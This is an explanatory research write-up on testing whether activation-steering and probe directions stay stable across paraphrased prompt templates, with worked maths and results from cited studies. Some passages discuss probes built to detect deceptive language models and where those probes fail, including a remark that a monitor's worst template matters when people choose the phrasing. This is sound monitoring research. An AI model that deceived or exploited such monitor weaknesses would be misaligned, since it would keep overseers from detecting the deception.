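Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a fixed direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. This can happen even if the concept's representation stays the same, because $J_x$ depends on the whole prompt. Steering can also weaken because the model starts repeating itself. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations. The share of replies that were both fluent and on topic fell from 36% to 10% with a single contrastive vector, but only from 93%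 to 80% with a method that uses a subspace. The paper attributes the single vector's drop to repetitive loops, not to a change in the direction.

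## How can a direction be checked across paraphrased templates?

Anyone who wants to use a direction on other people's prompts needs to know how changing the template affects it. Testing this requires a set of templates that differ in known ways, a second concept for comparison, and at least one template not used to extract the direction.

### Writing the paraphrases

The easiest way is to start from one base template and change one part at a time. For a truth direction, the base could be "Is the following correct? Statement: [sentence] Answer:".

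| Change | Example | What may change with it |
|---|---|---|
| New words | "Is this statement accurate?" | Little, if the length is similar |
| New order | Statement first, question second | The model processes the statement before it sees the question |
| New field labels | "Claim:" instead of "Statement:" | The role the text seems to have |
| New answer cue | "My verdict is" instead of "Answer:" | The readout token |
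| New system prompt | "You work for a travel company." | The tone and caution of the answer |

Further templates can combine two or more of these changes. The rows run roughly from small changes to large ones, but this order is a guess. The researcher should finalize the list before extracting any directions, to avoid the temptation to drop a template whose direction differs from the others.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that field labels should be treated separately from instruction wording. The study looked for circuits, the sets of connections inside a model that matter most when it rates a text from 1 to 5. It found them for three rating tasks in two models, then repeated the search with reworded instructions, and again with both new wording and new field labels. In the task about whether one sentence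 follows from another, for example, "Premise:" and "Hypothesis:" became "Statement A:" and "Statement B:".

The table below gives the overlap with the original circuit, measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Each circuit consists of the 100 strongest connections. The first column of results repeats the split-half check, giving the overlap between circuits from two halves of the same data.

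| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Reworded | Reworded, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75% | 60% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inference | 62% | 74% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 35% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B, inference | 65% | 54% | 43% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does, and that renaming the labels lowers the overlap by another 10 to 25 points. That range is a fair summary, although single results at other circuit sizes vary from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 44. The comparison with resampling is less certain, because in the similarity task rewording lowers the overlap to 16 to 18 points below the split-half value. The split-half value may also be too low as a ceiling, since each half contains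 fewer examples and the two halves contain different ones.

The labels may not account for all of the additional loss, since the third version also rephrases the question. More importantly, the experiment compares which connections matter and doesn't extract a vector. Two templates can use the same attention heads but produce different vectors, or use different heads and produce similar ones. The result therefore doesn't predict how much a direction will change, but it is a reason to test new labels separately.

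### Making sure the templates ask for the same thing

A paraphrase that changes the request would make a direction look less stable than it is. The simplest check is to have the model judge the same statements in every template and compare its answers statement by statement. If asking whether a statement is "correct" and whether it is "accurate" leads to the same verdict on 98 of 100 statements, the model treats the two questions alike, at least for these statements. If the verdicts agree on only 70, a difference between the directions may reflect a different judgement. The scoring has to treat "yes" and "true" as the same verdict, or it will count matching answers as disagreements. Somebody should also read the templates, because two different questions can have the same answers on a narrow set of examples.

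The paraphrases in *SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) show how easily rewording can change a statement's meaning. SteerVLM is a small trained module that steers a vision-language model, here LLaVA-1.5-7B, towards one statement and away from another. The user might enter "Bright colors are energizing" as the target and "Bright colors are overwhelming" as its opposite. Siyakumar and colleagues had GPT-4o write five variations of each of three such pairs, then had another language model score how well the steering worked. The means below are calculated from the individual scores.

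| Topic | Original pair | Mean of five variations | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Bright colours | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| House plants | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

On average, the variations work as well as the originals. The largest drop, from 0.84 to 0.67, comes from "Bright shades make me feel awake" and "Bright shades feel chaotic", which arguably describe something else. Part of the spread may also be noise, because the main evaluation uses only 20 test samples per topic.

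Siyakumar and colleagues also measured how similar each variation is to the original, using the cosine between sentence embeddings from Qwen3-8B. This similarity predicted the steering score poorly. The pair about "bold tones" had the lowest combined similarity in its group (0.77 and 0.75) but still scored 0.835, while the pair that scored 0.67 was closer to the original (0.83 and 0.85). A similarity score from an embedding model therefore can't replace checking the request itself.

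SteerVLM has no fixed direction to compare, because its module uses the activations of both statements to calculate a new shift for every token in every layer. Training may also have made the module insensitive to differences in wording. The scores therefore measure how robust this module is in use. A plain difference of means has no such training and could change more under the same variations.

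### Extracting one direction per template

Each template should contribute one direction, extracted by the same method from the same number of examples. The layer should also be the same for all templates of one concept. It can differ between concepts, since *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* found that the layers where steering works vary widely among them.

Before comparing directions, the researcher has to confirm that each one works on its own template. A direction used for detection should have a good AUROC on statements that were not used to extract it. A steering vector should have a clearly larger effect than a random vector of the same length. A direction that fails its test can still have a high cosine with the others, as Nadaf's failed task vectors did. The researcher should report the failure because it shows that the method doesn't work in that template, but the cosines with that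 direction provide little evidence about the concept.

The cosines between the remaining directions then need the correction for sampling noise, which requires a split-half cosine for each template.

### The crossed comparison

The crossed comparison extends the baseline of an unrelated concept in the same template by extracting a direction for each concept in both templates. If the directions mainly represent their concepts, directions for the same concept in different templates should be more similar than directions for different concepts in the same template.

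The second concept should be one that could plausibly be confused with the first because of the template. For truth, a good choice is whether a statement is about a city in Europe. The questions "Is the following correct?" and "Is the following about Europe?" have the same possible answers, which could be "yes" or "no" in template A and "1" or "0" in template B. If a direction mostly represents the word the model is about to produce, the truth and Europe directions will be similar within each template.

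In an invented example, the first two entries of a vector stand for truth and Europe, and the last two stand for the answer words of templates A and B. The number $t$ is the length of the answer-word component divided by the length of the concept component.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{truth, A} &= (1, 0, t, 0) & \text{truth, B} &= (1, 0, 0, t)\\
\text{Europe, A} &= (0, 1, t, 0) & \text{Europe, B} &= (0, 1, 0, t)
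\end{aligned}$$

Every vector has a squared length of $1 + t^2$. The cosine between two vectors is $1/(1+t^2)$ for the same concept in two templates and $t^2/(1+t^2)$ for two concepts in the same template.

| Comparison | Passes ($t = 0.5$) | Fails ($t = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in A and truth in B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Europe in A and Europe in B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Truth in A and Europe in A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
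| Truth in B and Europe in B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Truth in A and Europe in B | 0 | 0 |
| Truth in B and Europe in A | 0 | 0 |

In the failing case, the template contributes more to each direction than the concept does. The last two rows, which change both concept and template, are still worth calculating because their cosine of 0 shows that the 0.2 between the two truth directions comes from something the templates share. A failed comparison therefore means that the concept is present but is the smaller part of the direction.

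The test can also be too easy to pass. When both groups of examples use the same template and the concepts don't share answer words, subtraction removes most of what the template adds. The directions for two unrelated concepts then have a cosine near zero, so even weak agreement across templates passes. The comparison is most useful when the template could dominate the direction, for example when the instruction itself creates the contrast.

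Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, used this test on directions for objects such as knives and gasoline. Their method is meant to stop robots from carrying out dangerous instructions. In models that turn camera images and written commands into actions, it weakens the directions of harmful concepts when the activations suggest a risk. Because a direction might reflect the phrasing of the example commands, they extracted each one again from different families of templates. For the knife, one family has commands to move it somewhere, another to pick it up and a third to interact with it in some way.

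They report that directions for the same concept from different templates had a "substantially higher" cosine similarity than directions for different concepts from the same template. Their table gives neither cosine, so the size of the difference is unclear. It does give results for the whole system rebuilt with each of two template families.

| Measure | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe commands carried out | 8.1% | 8.7% |
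| Tasks completed | 75.6% | 74.9% |

Differences of 0.6 and 0.7 points are small, given that the first measure has a spread of 1.2 points with the default settings in the paper's other experiments. The completion rate for those settings is 59.2% elsewhere in the paper, on what should be the same benchmark, so the rates in this table may come from a different configuration.

Similar safety results across templates are also weak evidence that the directions are similar. When Wen and colleagues shuffled the danger scores among the harmful concepts, the rate of unsafe commands carried out rose only from 7.8% to 13.1%. Safety results might also change little when directions differ between templates.

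The missing cosines matter more because of how Wen and colleagues extract directions. They take the first principal component of activations from sentences that all mention the concept, with no contrasting group. If the mean activation stays in, as in the paper's formal analysis, the component will mostly follow that mean, which is likely to be similar for every concept. Different concepts would then also have high cosines, so the crossed comparison is a good safeguard here. If the mean is removed first, the component represents how the sentences differ from each other, even though the concept is in all of them.

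Even if the direction for "knife" clearly passes the check, it could represent the word rather than the object, because the sentence generator had to include the exact noun in every sentence. Adding a template family that says "blade" or describes the object without naming it would test this.

### Leaving one template out

High cosines don't guarantee that a direction works on a new template, and low ones don't rule it out. A more direct test is to leave one template out:

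1. Extract a direction in every template except one, scale each to length 1 and average them.
2. Use the average on the remaining template, with statements that played no part in the extraction. Measure both detection and steering.
3. Compare the results with those of a direction extracted in that template, which serves as a ceiling, and with those of an unrelated concept's direction as a floor.
4. Repeat until every template has been the one left out.

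The researcher must choose the layer, steering strength and detection cut-off using only the other templates. Tuning any of them on the held-out template means that template is no longer unseen. It also helps to report accuracy at the fixed cut-off, since AUROC does not change when all the scores shift by the same amount. If five templates are near-copies of each other, leaving out one tests very little, so related templates, such as all those with new field labels, should be left out together.

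*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares persona vectors extracted from descriptions, dialogues and narration. Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits, usually computed as the difference in mean activations between responses that show the trait and responses that don't. The cosine similarities between vectors from different formats were below 0.5 in both OLMo-3 and Apertus-8B.

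| Vector from | Tested on description | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 25.9 | 14.5 | 14.8 | 18.4 | 14.5 |
| Dialogue | 12.7 | 18.6 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 5.3 |
| Narration | 23.0 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| All three combined | 21.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 15.6 |

The individual cells are more useful here than the mean. Vectors from description and narration look equally good on average, but the narration vector loses almost half of its effect on dialogue. In each column, the effect is largest where a vector is tested on its own format. On narration, the dialogue vector has only a quarter of the narration vector's effect. Results vary widely between prompts, with spreads of 17 to 32 around these averages, so small differences between cells mean little.

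Probes can also transfer well from one setting to another but poorly in reverse, which cosine similarity cannot show because it is symmetric. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that probes trained on deception a model chose by itself worked almost perfectly on deception it had been told to commit. Probes trained on instructed deception did worse on the spontaneous kind, and those meant to tell fabrication from omission did no better than chance. Testing only the first transfer would have suggested that the setting hardly matters.

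That paper also reports that the cosine between its two deception directions increased when the direction separating the two settings was removed from both. To apply the same diagnostic to templates, one can subtract the mean activation in template A from that in template B and remove the resulting direction from $d_A$ and $d_B$. If the cosine rises a lot, much of the disagreement between $d_A$ and $d_B$ lies along the removed direction; if it hardly changes, the disagreement lies elsewhere.

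*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses a more demanding steering test for task vectors. It extracts the vectors separately from open-ended English prompts, open-ended French prompts and multiple-choice questions. The test prompt then gives three examples of the target task followed by two of translating English into French. Most models would keep translating, so the vector has to bring the model back to the target task, and making it answer in the right form isn't enough. This would address the doubt about Nadaf's test prompts, which name the task.

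### Reporting the worst template

Results should be reported separately for each concept because pooling concepts can create misleading correlations. They should include the result for the worst template as well as the mean across templates. For a monitor, the worst template matters more if people can choose how to phrase a prompt.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether a system prompt had asked Gemma 2 9B to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on ten datasets of more realistic deception. The probe trained on the standard pair of instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.69. On one dataset, in which models lie about known facts under pressure, its AUROC was 0.37, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

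Natarajan and colleagues then varied the pair of instructions. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the training facts. It explained 71.0% in Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than most models studied in this field. These are among the largest reported effects of prompt choice.

But these results aren't estimates of paraphrase sensitivity. Of the 57 pairs that Natarajan and colleagues generated, 23 target particular kinds of behaviour, such as bluffing or concealment, so probes from them should perform differently. Seven of those 23 are controls about non-deceptive behaviour. The other 34 pairs vary the framing without targeting a kind of deception, so analysing only those would come closer to measuring the effect of wording. The 70.6% also describes probe performance, and two probes can perform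 differently even when their directions are similar.

The study also shows why the choice of template must not depend on the test data. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best behaviour-specific pair for each dataset after seeing the results, the mean AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.80, which they label an oracle result. When they picked one pair for all datasets using a small validation sample, it rose only to 0.72. The gap shows how much reporting only the best template could overstate a direction's performance.

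### What averaging over templates gains

If each template adds its own component to a shared one, averaging should weaken the additions. Write the direction from template $k$ as $d_k = s + u_k$, where $s$ is the shared component. As before, assume that the $u_k$ are perpendicular to $s$ and to each other, and that each has $r$ times the squared length of $s$. The average over $K$ templates is

$$\bar d = s + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k.$$

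The squared length of the sum of the $u_k$ is $K r \lVert s\rVert^2$, because perpendicular vectors add by squares. Dividing the sum by $K$ divides its squared length by $K^2$, which leaves $r\lVert s\rVert^2/K$. The dot product of $\bar d$ with $s$ is still $\lVert s\rVert^2$, so

$$\cos(\bar d, s) = \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert \cdot \lVert s\rVert\sqrt{1 + r/K}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r/K}}.$$

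When the directions from two templates have a cosine of 0.3, $r$ is 7/3, or about 2.3. The last column below gives the cosine between the average direction and the direction from a new template, $1/\sqrt{(1+r/K)(1+r)}$.

| Templates averaged | Cosine with the shared component | Cosine with a new template's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
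| 22 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The first few templates help most. However many templates are averaged, the values in the last column cannot exceed 0.55, because the new template's direction includes a component specific to that template. A modest cosine with a held-out template's direction therefore doesn't mean that averaging has failed. Measuring detection and steering on the held-out template is a better test.

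The combined persona vector in Apertus-8B gives a rough idea of what to expect in practice. Its mean effect of 17.8 is no better than that of the best single vectors, but its lowest effect, 15.6, is higher than the lowest effect of any other vector in the table. We would hope for this pattern, although the differences are small relative to the spread. The test is also not held out, because the combination includes the format used for testing.

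The formula has an important limit. Suppose all templates also add the same unwanted component $c$, with $q$ times the squared length of $s$ and perpendicular to everything else. Then

$$\cos(\bar d, s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + q + r/K}}, \qquad \cos(d_A, d_B) = \frac{1+q}{1+q+r}.$$

If $c$ is as long as $s$, the first cosine cannot rise above 0.71 even with unlimited templates. The agreement between two templates, however, rises from 0.30 to 0.46, so the confound makes the direction look more stable. The held-out test also fails to detect the confound if the last template contains it too. Possible confounds include the word "knife" in every command and any phrase that a language model tends to use when it writes all the paraphrases.

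Removing a suspected confound requires varying it deliberately. For example, if a truth direction might represent the answer "yes", half of the templates can ask "Is the following true?" and the other half "Is the following false?". The correct answer for a true statement is then "yes" in one half and "no" in the other, so the component for the answer word cancels in the average across templates. The check on the model's answers must count "no" as correct for true statements in the reversed templates.

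### Do persona vectors agree across instruction pairs?

Many recent papers already extract a direction from several pairs of instructions, so they have most of the data for these checks. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses eight instructions for a trait and eight against it, each with 15 questions. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses five of each. Both take means to get one vector per trait, which reduces the influence of any single wording but doesn't show how much the direction varies between wordings.

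*PERSONA* (2026) varies which language model writes the instructions, extracts new vectors for LLaMA-3-8B each time and compares scores on a personality benchmark. It concludes that the method is robust to the choice of writer. This is a useful test of behaviour, but like the robot study's safety results, it doesn't show whether the vectors themselves are similar, since quite different vectors can produce similar scores.

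*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* comes closest to measuring agreement. It uses five instruction pairs with 100 questions each, giving 500 difference vectors per trait at every layer. One of its measures is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of these vectors at the last prompt token. Layers with a high average tend to be good for steering.

This average is an imprecise measure of agreement between instructions because it mixes three kinds of pairs. Of the 124,750 pairs among the 500 vectors, 99,000 differ in both instruction and question, 24,750 differ only in question, and 1,000 differ only in instruction. A low average could therefore come from the instructions or from the questions. Reporting the three averages separately would need no new data, and the 1,000 pairs with the same question show the effect of wording most clearly.

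The paper separates variation across instruction pairs from variation across questions in another measure, called concept granularity. For some traits, the instruction pairs agree on any given question, but the direction changes from one question to the next. Higher granularity was associated with lower steering quality (correlation −0.46). If a check paraphrased the instruction but kept the questions fixed, the direction for these traits would look stable despite the larger variation across questions. The check therefore has to vary the questions as well as the templates.
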